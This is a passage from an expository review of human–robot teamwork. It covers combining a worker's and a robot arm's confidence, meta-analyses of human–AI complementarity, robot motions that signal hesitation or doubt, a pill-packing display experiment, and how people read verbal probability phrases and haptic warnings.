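Multiplying odds assumes conditional independence, which means that among boxes in the same true condition, the arm's errors don't tend to coincide with the worker's. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) treat this as an idealised baseline in which neither has seen the other's judgement, and acknowledge that many real workplaces don't meet it.

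Shared evidence is a common reason that multiplying a person's odds by a robot's overstates their combined confidence. Suppose a robot arm and a worker both judge a box from the same photograph, and each is 80% sure that it is sound. Multiplying their odds of 4 to 1 gives 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the worker has only read the photograph in the same way as the robot, her opinion adds nothing, and the right figure is still 80%. Feeling the weight of the box would give her evidence that isn't in the photograph.

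In the model of shared confidence, the benefit shrinks quickly as the two people's noise becomes correlated. If the correlation is ρ, the √2 in the formula becomes √(2(1 + ρ)). Two equally good observers gain 41% in sensitivity when their noise is independent, but only 15% when the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, a weaker partner helps only if their sensitivity is more than 73% of the stronger one's, and at a correlation of 1 no pair gains.

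Koriat's data show a similar effect. He had people judge the same lines and shapes twice, a week apart, and treated each person's two sessions as a pair. On items that most people got right, the surer of a person's two answers was right 2.7 percentage points more often than the less sure one. When the two answers came from different people, the difference was 6.6 points. One person's two sets of decisions had a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.02 for two different people's.

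Overlapping errors limit what any rule for combining answers can achieve. Suppose a robot judges 80 of 100 boxes correctly and a person judges 70 correctly, with independent errors. Both would be right on 56 boxes, only the robot on 24, only the person on 14, and neither on 6. If they keep every answer they agree on, they must settle more than 24 of the 38 disagreements correctly to beat the robot alone. If the person is instead wrong on every box the robot gets wrong, the person can never correct the robot, so no way of settling disagreements can beat the robot alone.

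Campagner and colleagues also conclude, more generally, that a pair's gain depends on whether either member can recognise and correct the other's errors. They illustrate this with seven clinical case studies, in which the machine was a diagnostic aid, not a robot. Some pairs gained even though people relied too much on the machine's answer, as long as the two made different errors.

### Tests with robots

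Bhattacharyya, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) applied slating to a robot task in *Towards Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Robotics*. One hundred people each completed 100 trials. In each trial, they used a keyboard to steer two simulated robots through a narrow gap, for six seconds each. One robot responded to commands after 50 milliseconds and the other took longer. They then judged which robot was more responsive and rated their confidence on a four-step scale. The program reduced the difference in delay after two right answers in a row and increased it after a wrong one, to keep the task from becoming too easy or too hard.

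In an experiment with people only, Bhattacharyya and colleagues paired participants in the analysis and found that the answer given with more confidence was right significantly more often than the answers of the more accurate member of each pair. The benefit disappeared when both members' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

In *Group Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation* (2025), Nguyen, Fleming and colleagues excluded 20 people who had scored below 65% or had given nearly the same rating every time, and formed all 3,160 possible pairs from the other 80. The gain from slating shrank as the difference in skill grew, and pairs whose success rates differed by more than 8 percentage points did worse than their better member. Pairs gained when at least one member's confidence was informative, but when neither's was, they did worse than their better member alone.

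These studies measure "calibration" as the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, which is slightly different from a match between confidence and success. A person who gives 95% to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one gets a perfect score, though both numbers may be far too high. Slating needs ratings that separate right answers from wrong ones, but it also needs both members to use the scale the same way.

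Each participant belongs to 79 of the 3,160 pairs, so the pairs provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. For pairs in which both members had informative confidence, the paper reports a t value of 1.39 with p < 0.0001, but that t value would normally give a p of about 0.17. The benefit is better supported for pairs in which only one member had informative confidence, where t was 10.86.

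In *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions*, Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues (2025) replaced the second person with a computer aid. They recruited 100 people for a similar driving task and analysed data from 80. After choosing a robot and rating their confidence, participants saw the aid's choice and confidence and could change their answer. The aid was set to be right 70% of the time rather than analysing the driving, and its confidence came from ratings that earlier participants had given at the same difficulty. For 42 people, these ratings came from participants whose confidence had been informative, and for the other 38, from participants whose confidence had been close to useless.

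When the person and the aid disagreed, slating was more accurate than letting the person decide after seeing the aid's answer. With the informative aid, slating was right 64.3% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people's final answers. Slating also beat a learning algorithm that chose between the two answers. People's final answers were still better than their first ones. With the informative aid, they corrected a wrong answer about four times as often as they abandoned a right one. With the uninformative aid, they made the two kinds of change almost equally often.

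The paper also gives accuracies of 75.0% for slating with the informative aid and 70.5% with the uninformative one. It doesn't explain why the 75.0% differs from the 64.3%, which may cover only disagreements. If the 75.0% and 70.5% cover all trials, slating with the informative aid beat the aid's own 70% by five points, while the uninformative aid brought almost no gain. In a further analysis of the uninformative aid, the better member did slightly better than slating because the aid was often confident but wrong. The reported t value of 1.15 is too small to establish that difference.

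Both experiments used conditions that favored independent judgments. The researchers paired people who had driven on separate occasions, and the computer aid's errors depended on difficulty but were otherwise random. A real robot that judges from the same camera feed as its operator would lose part of this advantage. The results therefore support slating for two separate opinions of similar quality, but provide little evidence about slating when both opinions are based on the same video.

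### Do pairs beat their better member?

A human–robot pair achieves complementarity, which some researchers call synergy, when it performs better than either member would alone. This is a stricter test than whether the robot helps the person, because a pair can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the robot alone.

The broadest evidence on complementarity comes mainly from AI advice on screens, not from robots. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in October 2026, with an almost entirely new set of studies. Both express results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation. A positive g means the human–AI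 pair did better.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Pair compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with its better member | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% interval for the comparison with the better member | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| Results behind that comparison | 370 | 171 |

On average, AI helped people, but using the better of the two alone would have worked better. These averages don't measure what share of pairs outperformed both the person and the AI alone, and the results varied widely. In the 2024 analysis, compared with the better of the two alone, pairs gained when the person was better than the AI (g = +0.46) and lost when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One experiment used the same design and AI accuracy for several tasks. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together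 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A more accurate robot is also harder for the pair to match. If the robot in the earlier example were right 95% of the time instead of 80%, and the person still 70%, only the robot would be right in 28.5 cases out of 100 and only the person in 3.5. To match the robot, the pair would have to settle 89% of its disagreements correctly, up from 63% with the less accurate robot. Campagner and colleagues also found what they call a "dominance trap" in their clinical data, where a large advantage for the algorithm can make people correct it less.

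The 2024 analysis covers mostly older systems, and in more than 95% of them the person made the final decision, so it is better evidence of how people weigh advice than of what a good combining rule could achieve. The loss appeared only in tasks that involved choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27). In tasks that involved creating content, the average effect was positive but too uncertain to count as a gain.

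The 2026 update also has weaknesses. Only 171 of its 1,955 results could be used to test for complementarity, because most experiments never measured the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed studies, which tend to lag behind the newest models. Still, two largely separate collections of experiments gave results in the same direction. The update also found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although other features of those experiments could explain this. At the packing station, the arm would judge the photograph and the worker would judge the weight, instead of both judging the whole box.

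### When a person's confidence follows the machine's

People who work together tend to become similarly confident. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (2026) reviews earlier work in which pairs gradually adopted the same words for how sure they were, and those whose language converged more also gained more accuracy. A common scale helps two equally skilled people, but a person working with a machine may end up doing all the adjusting.

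In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people working on a screen used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. The AI was right in 80% of its cases and showed an average confidence of 80.4%. People were right about 64% of the time throughout. In the middle stage they stated their own confidence before seeing the AI's on each case, yet their average confidence moved towards the AI's, and part of the shift remained after the AI had gone. It made no significant difference whether the AI advised them, shared the decision through slating, or decided alone while they watched.

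The shift made calibration worse for most participants. During the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to the AI's confidence made them more overconfident. Suppose a person who is right 64% of the time starts reporting 80% confidence. If she disagrees with an AI that is also 80% confident, slating has to pick between their answers at random. But given her real accuracy, the AI's answer has a 69% chance of being right. In the groups that used slating, people with worse calibration also had lower joint accuracy.

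Li and colleagues had no group that worked through all three stages without an AI, so practice may account for some of the change. But some people whose confidence started above the AI's became less confident, which a general rise in confidence would not explain.

A shift in average confidence harms calibration but need not make the two opinions depend on the same evidence. They do come to share evidence when people revise a particular answer after seeing the machine's. In the advice groups, average confidence was about 8 points away from the AI's in first answers and only 3 points away in final answers. If the worker starts out 70% sure that the box is spoiled, sees the arm's 80% for "sound" and moves to 55% for "sound", multiplying her new odds by the arm's gives 83% for "sound". The correct figure from their separate opinions is 63%. The higher figure counts the arm's evidence twice, so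 the software should use the opinion she gave before she saw the display.

Telling people after each case whether they had been right weakened the shift. With this feedback, the gap between their confidence and the AI's was not significantly smaller after the AI was removed than at the start. Such feedback is harder to provide at a packing station, because the laboratory checks only the boxes that somebody doubted.

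## What does a robot's movement tell people about its doubt?

The worker at the packing station has to know how sure the arm is before she can weigh its judgement against her own. Many robot arms have no face, voice or screen, but people can watch them move. An embodied display shows a robot's uncertainty through its movement, such as a pause over a box.

A robot's movement can also reduce a person's doubt about what the robot is doing. For example, an arm can swing wide at the start so that a worker can see early which box it is heading for. This is different from revealing the robot's own doubt, as an arm does when it slows down because its software cannot tell two boxes apart. Researchers have mostly studied these two effects of movement separately.

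### Slower when less sure

Hough and Schlangen (2017), in *It's Not What You Do, It's How You Do It*, built a robot that could communicate only through the movements it made while doing its task. They fitted an electromagnet to a three-axis computer-controlled machine so that it could pick up magnetic puzzle pieces. A person told it in German which piece to take and where to put it. The speech recogniser got about one word in five wrong, and the camera software often confused green pieces with blue ones.

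As the person speaks, the software gives each piece a probability of being the one they mean. Its confidence, E, is the gap between the two highest probabilities. Once the magnet is over a piece, the robot waits before picking it up:

wait = 3 seconds × (1 − E).

If the likeliest piece has a probability of 50% and the next one 30%, E is 0.2 and the robot waits 2.4 seconds. If the probabilities are 95% and 5%, E is 0.9 and the robot waits 0.3 seconds. The robot also moves more slowly when it is less confident. The wait gives the person time to object. If the person says "no" and names another piece, the robot rules out its first choice and looks for a new one.

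Twelve students watched videos of this robot and of a second version, which always moved at the same speed and waited 1.5 seconds. After each piece, they rated how well the robot had understood and how confident it was in its decisions. Among the 11 who followed the instructions, confidence ratings correlated with the software's measure at 0.73 when the timing varied and 0.40 when it was fixed. Ratings of understanding correlated strongly with the software's measure for both versions (0.92 and 0.84), so the varied timing mainly helped people judge confidence.

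The 88 ratings behind each correlation come from 11 people watching the same eight clips, which is a small basis for a general claim. Hough and Schlangen also put each person's ratings on a common scale before comparing them. The result shows that viewers could tell the more confident clips from the less confident ones, but not that they would take a wait of 2.4 seconds to mean any particular probability. A worker would need a probability to multiply the arm's odds by her own.

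### Hesitation over who goes first

People also hesitate when two hands go for the same object. *Did you see it hesitate?* (Moon, Parker and colleagues, 2011) studied whether a robot arm could use this kind of hesitation to settle such conflicts. *Gesture, Gaze, Touch, and Hesitation* (Hart, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team recorded human hesitations. Two male students sat across a small table from each other with motion sensors on their right arms. Each touched a sponge in the middle of the table when he heard a tone through his headphones, and sometimes both reached for it at once.

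The researchers extracted an acceleration profile from these recordings, which describes how a person's hand speeds up and slows down when they stop partway through a reach. Ratios between the profile's accelerations and times define the gesture, and the researchers gave the robot's movement the same ratios.

They then filmed a robot arm and a researcher reaching for the same place. In some videos the arm kept going and collided, in others it avoided a collision with a standard robotic movement, and in the rest it made the copied gesture. The 58 survey participants saw the gesture as hesitating and yielding, and found the robot more humanlike than when it used the standard movement. In a second study, 24 people who worked beside an arm that reached into the same container of parts also recognised the gesture.

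People recognised the gesture, but *What should a robot do?* (Moon, 2012) found that it neither significantly improved nor worsened their opinion of the robot or the team's performance, compared with abrupt avoidance. *Negotiating with robots*, Moon's 2017 doctoral thesis, describes software that adjusts the arm's movement as the person reacts, so that the two can negotiate who goes first. This two-way exchange ended conflicts sooner and significantly improved the result of the shared task.

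This hesitation concerns a different question from the one the puzzle robot faced. In *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts*, Moon, Hashmi and Van der Loos (2021) describe uncertainty about who should get access to a shared resource first. The arm's software may have no uncertainty about where the container is or what it holds. The person and robot can settle the order between themselves, but giving way would not reveal whether a box of pills is sound. A worker who has just reached towards a box may still be unable to tell which kind of hesitation she is seeing.

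### Confident, curious, hesitant or afraid

In July 2026, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, proposed a more detailed vocabulary for movements that express doubt. They begin by splitting the velocity v of the gripper into two parts. The first is its progress towards the target,

ρ = v · ĝ,

where ĝ is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the gripper to the target. A positive ρ means that the gripper is getting closer, and a negative one that it is backing away. The rest of the velocity is sideways and changes the angle from which a camera on the robot's wrist sees the target.

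This split gives four basic movements: approach, pause, retreat, and "probe", an arc around the target at a constant distance. A fifth, "twitch", covers tilts and shivers that leave the gripper where it is. Eleven measurements, which Bector and colleagues call descriptors, specify how the robot performs them:

- the acceleration of the approach
- the number and length of the pauses
- the number, distance and acceleration of the retreats
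- the horizontal and vertical angles of the probes
- the angle and speed of the tilts
- the size of the shivers

In a test of the scheme, 55 people watched four animations of an arm approaching an object. For each one, they chose from "confident", "curious", "hesitant", "fearful", "none" and "other".

| Intended state | How the arm moved | People who chose that state |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Direct approach with one pause | 47 |
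| Curious | Approach with sideways turns and two pauses | 29 |
| Hesitant | Slow approach with five pauses and three slow retreats | 34 |
| Fearful | Four pauses, one abrupt retreat and a shiver | 38 |

The most common answer for each animation was the intended one, but 13 people thought the curious arm was hesitant and 14 thought the hesitant arm was fearful. Participants saw all four animations together and could match some by elimination, so the task was easier than judging a single robot at work.

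The confusion between the curious and hesitant movements would matter at the packing station. Bector and colleagues designed the curious movement for a robot with incomplete information and the hesitant one for a robot with conflicting information. A worker who could tell them apart would know whether to let the arm finish looking or inspect the box herself.

In a second test, participants compared pairs of animations that differed in one descriptor, and had a clear preference in 13 of 20 comparisons. Fifty-four of the 55 participants judged the hesitant arm more hesitant when it retreated more often, and longer pauses and a slower approach had a similar effect. But the same three changes also made the fearful arm look more fearful, and longer pauses made no clear difference to how curious the curious arm looked. People seem to interpret a pause together with the movements around it, so lengthening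 the pause alone may strengthen the wrong impression.

The designers chose these movements by hand. Hough and Schlangen connected waiting and speed to a robot's actual doubt, but Bector and colleagues have not yet done so with their movements. Their study therefore tests whether people recognise performed hesitation, not whether they can tell how sure a working robot is.

### Unsure or unable?

Bector and colleagues point out that a robot can be physically capable of a task and still be unsure what it is looking at. A robot can also be sure but incapable, as when it has established that a cup is too heavy for it. Their scheme has no obvious place for such a robot, because the scheme's five states (the fifth is complete inactivity) run from sure and capable to very unsure and incapable.

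Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, designed movements for a robot that can't complete its task. A robot that stops when it fails may leave people wondering what it was trying to do. The paper's program instead computes an "attempt", in which the gripper stays at the point of failure while the elbow, shoulder and base imitate the movement the gripper would have made. When a cup is too heavy, the gripper holds on to it and the elbow rises. When a shelf won't move, the robot's body pushes forward while its hand stays against the shelf.

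In preliminary tests, people preferred attempts to be faster than the return movement and to be repeated three times rather than once. For the main experiment, Kwon and colleagues showed 120 people videos of one of five impossible tasks. Half saw attempts, and half saw a robot repeat the failing action with the same timing. Of those who saw the attempts, 95% ranked the right goal first, compared with 60% of the others. The cause was harder to identify. Out of five possible causes, the right one had an average rank of 2.0 among people who saw the attempts and 3.0 among the others.

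The method works because the rest of the robot's body can imitate the movement the robot is unable to make. Kwon and colleagues note that it can't express limits of perception, so it doesn't help an arm that cannot see through foil. It also can't show whether the cup is too heavy or the robot too weak, though a person who wants to help may not need to know.

### Making the goal obvious

In 2013, Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa studied people's doubt about a robot's goal and distinguished two properties of its movement. A movement is predictable if it follows the path people would expect once they know the goal. It is legible if people can confidently infer the right goal from only the first part of the path. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa then developed a way to compute legible paths.

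They model the observer as someone who expects efficient movement. Suppose the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q. The probability that it is heading for goal G is

P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × exp(−C − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) × P(G).

C is the cost of the path so far, and V_G is the lowest possible cost of reaching G from a given point. P(G) is the probability of G before the robot moved, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because C is the same for every goal, the movement shifts probability toward the goals whose remaining cost it has reduced most. The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal along the path, with more weight on the early part, and the program bends the path to raise that score.

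In a simple example, two boxes sit 20 cm apart, one to the left and one to the right, and the gripper starts 40 cm in front of the midpoint between them. Both boxes are equally likely to be the target at first, and the remaining cost is the square of the remaining distance, measured in units of 10 cm. If the gripper heads straight for the right-hand box, it has moved 2.5 cm to the right a quarter of the way there, and the formula gives that box a probability of 73%. If it instead bends its path and is already 5 cm to the right by then, the probability is 88%.

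Under the formula, the probability keeps rising as the arm moves further right, from 98% at 10 cm to 99.97% at 20 cm, which is well outside both boxes. A real observer might by then think that the arm was going somewhere else or had broken down. Dragan and Srinivasa noticed that their program could make paths arbitrarily strange in this way, so they limited the path's total cost.

One study tested seven paths in slow videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals. People stopped the video as soon as they felt confident which goal it was, and 297 of them gave usable answers. Moderately exaggerated paths did significantly better than the direct one, and a cost limit of 40 gave the best results. Raising the limit to 320 brought no further gain, and with that path people tended either to guess the goal at once or to wait until the end.

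Dragan and Srinivasa therefore showed 90 more people only the first half of a path. People were more confident with the limit of 40 than with 320, and with 320 they believed more strongly that the dot was heading for neither goal. The paper gives a p value of 0.45 for the difference in confidence, but this is apparently a misprint, since the reported t value of 2.43 implies a p value of about 0.02.

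Legible paths have other drawbacks and limits. If an obstacle stands near the robot's route, the program may steer the robot closer to it to make the goal clearer. With three goals in a row, bending the path can't make the middle one more obvious, because a bend in either direction suggests one of the others. The method also depends on knowing how people expect the robot to move, which is harder to work out for a whole arm than for a dot.

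Legible motion is also designed for a robot that knows its goal. Suppose the arm's software gives only a 55% chance that the worker meant the right-hand box. A wide, early swing to the right would correctly show her where the arm is going, but she might also conclude that it had understood her. Hough and Schlangen's robot largely avoids this problem by showing its choice first and then its confidence. People can tell which piece it has chosen from where it stops, and how sure it is from how long it waits there.

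### Is movement easy to read?

Designers often favour movement because people read one another's bodies without being taught. But slow movement can have many causes, and people may pick the wrong one. *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (2018) found that speed and pauses changed how confident and competent a robot arm seemed, and also how heavy people thought its load was. A worker who sees the arm slow down might reasonably think that the box is full rather than that the robot is unsure.

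Bangalore Raghu, Soukhovei and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dance2Hesitate* that a pause or slow approach may suggest caution, uncertainty or deference in one setting, and a malfunction or inefficiency in another. A robot may also move slowly to keep people comfortable. *But where are you going* cites experiments in which faster robots made people more anxious and raised their reported workload, especially at close range. A factory that slows a robot arm whenever someone stands nearby will also make the arm look unsure.

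One response is to look for forms of hesitation that are harder to mistake for something else. Bangalore Raghu and colleagues had 11 dancers guide a robot arm by hand towards a tower of wooden blocks with slight, significant or extreme hesitancy. The start and the target stayed the same, so the 66 recordings differ mainly in how the dancers expressed hesitation. The recordings could be used to train a robot with an adjustable level of hesitancy. Experiments with observers would still be needed to find out what other people see in the movements, because the recordings show only what the dancers intended.

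Most of the evidence that people can read doubt in movement comes from studies where participants got hints about what to look for, which a worker doesn't get in the middle of a shift. Hough and Schlangen asked viewers how confident the robot was, which already suggests that its movement expresses confidence. Bector and colleagues told participants that the arm was performing expressive behaviours, then had them start by describing each animation in their own words. The most frequent word for the hesitant arm was "confused".

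Even a worker who knows that pauses can express doubt has to allow for their other causes. Suppose the arm is unsure about 10 boxes in 100 and pauses at nine of them. It also pauses at nine of the other 90, because somebody's hand is in the way or a cable sticks. Half of its 18 pauses have nothing to do with doubt. If engineers cut those other pauses from nine to one, nine pauses in ten would indicate doubt, although the arm would still pause at the same nine boxes it was unsure about. They could get a similar result by having the arm signal doubt with a movement it never makes for any other reason, but the worker would have to learn what that movement meant.

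## How do people act on a robot's stated confidence?

Schömbs and colleagues used their packing station to study how workers choose a pile for a box when they can see that the arm is unsure about it. The arm showed its confidence either with icons on a small screen or through its movement, with a scaled-up version of the waiting and slowness that Hough and Schlangen gave their puzzle robot.

### The pill-packing experiment

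Thirty-six people took part. Half had no experience with robots, and the rest knew only everyday machines such as robot vacuum cleaners.

For 18 people, the arm carried a phone that showed 100 small pill boxes. The number of white boxes equalled the arm's confidence in percent, but the screen didn't show the percentage itself. For the other 18, the arm hovered over each box for up to 6 seconds and then took between 5 and 10 seconds to carry it to the package. The less confident it was, the longer it took at both steps. At 19% confidence, it waited 4.9 seconds and travelled for 9. At 95%, it waited 0.3 seconds and travelled for just over 5, and at 100% it didn't wait.

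Everyone packed three batches of ten packages, in varying order. In one batch, the arm showed 100% confidence in every box. In the "high" batch, it showed 90–99% for eight boxes and 15–25% for the other two. In the "low" batch, it showed 15–25% for eight boxes and 90–99% for the other two.

| Batch | Boxes shown at 90% or more | Packages shipped, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 8.4 |
| High | 8 | 7.2 |
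| Low | 2 | 1.9 |

People shipped almost as many packages as there were high-confidence boxes, so they evidently paid attention to what the arm showed. People who watched the movement shipped an average of 7.0 packages per batch, while people who had the screen shipped 4.7 (p = 0.002). In the 100% batch, 12 of the 18 people in the movement group shipped all ten packages, compared with 7 of 18 in the screen group. The paper emphasizes this second comparison but reports no test of it. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p value of about 0.18, so chance could easily explain that difference.

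Six of the 18 screen users changed their minds during the 100% batch and moved a package from one pile to the other. Nobody in the movement group did (Fisher's test, p ≈ 0.02).

After each batch, participants also rated how much they trusted the robot. The ratings did not differ significantly between the two displays or the three levels of confidence, even though people relied on the arm to different degrees. However, a study of 36 people could miss a modest difference in trust.

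### A robot that is never in doubt

Asked open questions at the end, several screen users said the 100% batch had made them uneasy. One found the robot "too confident" to trust, and another wanted to see varied results before believing it was really working. Only a few people in the movement group had similar doubts.

It can be reasonable to trust a display less when it always shows 100%. Suppose a worker thinks there is a 5% chance that the display is stuck at 100%. She also expects a working arm to show less than full confidence in about one box in five, since the factory has just had a mishap. A working arm would then show 100% ten times in a row with a probability of only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, while a stuck display would always do so. After the tenth box, the chance that the display is stuck is

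0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.11) ≈ 0.33.

She began by thinking a fault unlikely, and ten perfect scores have raised it to one chance in three.

People were less suspicious of the same confidence when it was shown through the arm's movement. Schömbs and colleagues suggest that this is because an arm that never pauses looks like an arm doing its job, whereas a screen full of white icons draws attention to the robot's confidence. Many people may also not have realised that the arm's movement signalled complete certainty. Before the main experiment, 60 online raters watched video clips of the arm and sorted them by level of confidence. Those who saw the combination of waiting and slow travel recognised low confidence 97% of the time but full confidence only 50% of the time. With the icons, the figures were 83% and 77%.

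Schömbs and colleagues recommend that a robot that repeatedly reaches 100% confidence should show this through its movement. People would then probably ship more boxes, but partly because the extreme claim would be harder to notice. This would help a factory whose robot arm is always right. But if the arm's camera has frozen on a picture of a perfect box, people who see 100% on a screen and become suspicious might catch the fault.

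### How sure is sure enough?

Most of the screen users said they had set a confidence threshold, typically between 90% and 95%, and shipped only what was above it. Schömbs and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of a handheld gluten scanner, where people began to trust the device at about 75%. People in the movement group didn't mention thresholds and described the arm as either confident or not.

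Some people changed their thresholds during the task. One started to ship boxes at 90% confidence after seeing other boxes at around 20%. Another had meant to test every box below 100%, but then wondered whether a real robot could ever reach 100% and relaxed the rule for the last few boxes.

A simple calculation gives a threshold to compare these with. Let B be the cost of shipping a bad box and T the cost of a test, and suppose that the arm's confidence c is calibrated. Shipping the box costs (1 − c) × B on average, and testing it costs T. Shipping is therefore the cheaper choice when

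c > 1 − T/B.

A threshold of 95% is right for a factory where a bad box costs 20 times as much as a test, and 90% is right if it costs ten times as much. For a medicine that could seriously harm someone, the ratio may be more like 10,000 to one, which puts the threshold at 99.99%. By this standard the participants were not especially cautious, though one said they wouldn't give the pills to their own children.

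Under the formula, the person who saw the 20% boxes had no good reason to become more lenient, because the threshold depends on the two costs, and a worse box elsewhere in the batch changes neither. It would be different if the laboratory could take only a few boxes, because accepting one doubtful box could then mean turning away another.

In the experiment, however, testing cost nothing. With T = 0, the threshold is 100%, and participants would have lost nothing by sending every doubtful package for testing. Schömbs and colleagues acknowledge that they set no cost, and note that people did not test everything. Participants must have added some cost of their own, perhaps because they felt that a factory has to ship something.

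### What counted as a correct decision

Under the paper's strict scoring rule, shipping was correct if the arm showed 100% confidence, and testing was correct otherwise. The confidence values were drawn at random from the chosen ranges, and the scoring did not depend on whether any pills were really defective.

By that rule, every package that people shipped from the high batch was a mistake, and they shipped 7.2 out of ten. The rule also undercuts the apparent success of the movement display. Over the three batches, the movement group shipped about 6.9 more packages per person than the screen group. At most 3.2 of these can have come from the 100% batch, because the average there was already 8.4 and nobody could ship more than ten. At least 3.7 came from the other two batches, where the rule counts shipping as an error. The movement group thus made slightly more mistakes overall, by the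 paper's own definition. (The bound is approximate, since the paper adjusts its group averages for how much people trusted new technology in general.)

Participants never learned whether a package they had shipped was good, so they could not tell whether the arm's stated 95% confidence was accurate. No group worked without a confidence display, so the experiment compares two displays with each other but can't show whether either is better than none.

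The arm's behaviour may have added to the confusion, because it put every box into the package, including those at 15% confidence. One participant had assumed that a robot with no confidence in a box would not pack it, and several were happy to leave the decision entirely to the robot. For a person who takes packing as a sign of approval, packing a low-confidence box contradicts the arm's stated confidence.

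The experiment shows that the form of a display changes how much people rely on the robot, even when the underlying numbers are the same. Whether the change improves decisions depends on how often the arm is right when it reports 100% confidence. If it is always right, the screen group ran unnecessary tests. If one in ten of those boxes is bad, a worker who ships a whole batch sends out one bad box on average, and the screen group's caution would have prevented some of the harm.

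### The trouble with the word "uncertainty"

After each batch, Schömbs and colleagues asked people to estimate the robot's "average uncertainty (in %)", but analysed the answers as estimates of its confidence. A participant who took the question literally would have answered 0% for the batch in which the robot showed 100% confidence, and the researchers would have treated this as a complete misreading of the display.

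The true average confidence in the three batches was about 35%, 80% and 100%. The screen group's answers averaged 48%, 73% and 76%, and the movement group's averaged 54%, 80% and 88%. Both groups' averages are in the right order, so most people probably answered in terms of confidence. But if 4 of the 18 screen users had taken the question literally and answered 0% for the 100% batch, and the other 14 had answered 100%, the average would have been 78%, close to the 76% in the paper. The answers varied widely enough to fit such a mixture, though they don't prove it, so the estimates are a poor guide to how accurately people read either display.

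Bartneck and Moltchanova (2020), in *Expressing uncertainty in Human-Robot interaction*, ran into the same ambiguity when they asked 297 native English speakers online to match 16 phrases, such as "highly likely" and "little chance", with percentages. Many of the phrases appeared in sentences about a self-driving car, or about the participant as a driver. One set of questions asked for the likelihood that a phrase expressed, and the other for its certainty. "There is almost no chance that your car will crash" gives the crash a very low likelihood, but the speaker sounds very certain. When asked about certainty, some people apparently rated how certain the speaker sounded, and gave high percentages to phrases that describe improbable events.

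The phrases were also imprecise. The phrase alone could predict the percentage a person would choose to within ten points about 80% of the time. Predicting the phrase from the percentage was harder, and the best prediction was exactly right for only about a quarter of the answers. More than 70% of participants agreed on where "almost certainly", "better than even" and "almost no chance" belonged in the order. Among the other phrases, the only reliable distinction was between those for more than an even chance and those for less.

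It made little difference whether the sentence described something welcome, such as avoiding a collision, or something terrible. This surprising result may have to do with the setting. Bartneck and Moltchanova point out that participants could treat the survey as a puzzle and ignore the consequences, and that people in a self-driving car might have answered differently.

### Telling a passenger about a very small risk

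A very rare disaster is the hardest risk for any of these displays to convey. In his own summary of the study, Bartneck describes the problem as how to tell passengers that they will almost certainly survive the trip. "Almost certainly" is true but covers a very wide range of risks. Someone who took two trips a day could expect to survive for about ten days if each trip carried a 95% chance of survival, but for more than 13,000 years if one trip in ten million were fatal.

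The survey can't show whether people hear this difference, because its percentages went up in steps of ten. Someone who wanted to express a risk of one in a million had to choose between 0% and 10%. For one group of participants, the best prediction for "almost no chance" was 10%, which would be far too high for the risk of dying on a car journey. Bartneck and Moltchanova advise giving a number along with the words and avoiding negative phrases such as "probably not", which confused people. The advice is sensible, especially for tiny risks, where only a number can distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million. However, they did not test words and numbers together, and they note that answering a questionnaire is different from deciding whether to let the car drive.

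The screen at the packing station has 100 icons, so it can't show anything between 99% and 100%. For a factory that ships 10,000 boxes a day, 99% means about 100 bad boxes daily and 99.99% means one. A display for such decisions would need a different scale, such as the number of bad boxes expected per day.

Schömbs and colleagues also recommend explaining low probabilities, because people felt they understood the robot less well in the low batch than in the high one. They also cite earlier research in which people struggled to judge rare but serious events. But a box with 20% confidence is probably bad, so finding it bad would not be a rare event. The small risks were in the high batch, where people felt they understood the robot better. If rare events are harder to judge, that feeling may have been misplaced.

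### Passing on an uncertain warning

So far the arm has shown its confidence in every box. An engineer could instead keep the robot quiet until it is fairly sure, so that people hear only what they can rely on. In *Feeling Uncertain*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Driessen (2019) compared the two policies in a driving simulator. The simulated car sensed the traffic around it and warned its driver through a belt with 16 small vibrating motors.

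When the car could determine which lane another vehicle was in, the motor pointing towards that lane vibrated, more strongly as a collision came closer. When it could determine only that something was ahead or behind, the vibration swept back and forth across both lanes once a second. The warning became less specific as the car's information did, so the driver didn't have to interpret a separate confidence signal.

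Fourteen people drove at about 120 km/h in fog so thick that they could see only 33 metres, or one second, ahead. Occasionally, they approached a vehicle travelling at 80 km/h in their lane. On an open road, the car could always identify that vehicle's lane. In a tunnel, it could do so only within 33 metres, and it either gave no warning until then or warned the driver earlier without specifying the lane. Driessen measured how close each driver came to a crash by the shortest time to collision, the time left before impact if neither vehicle changed speed or direction.

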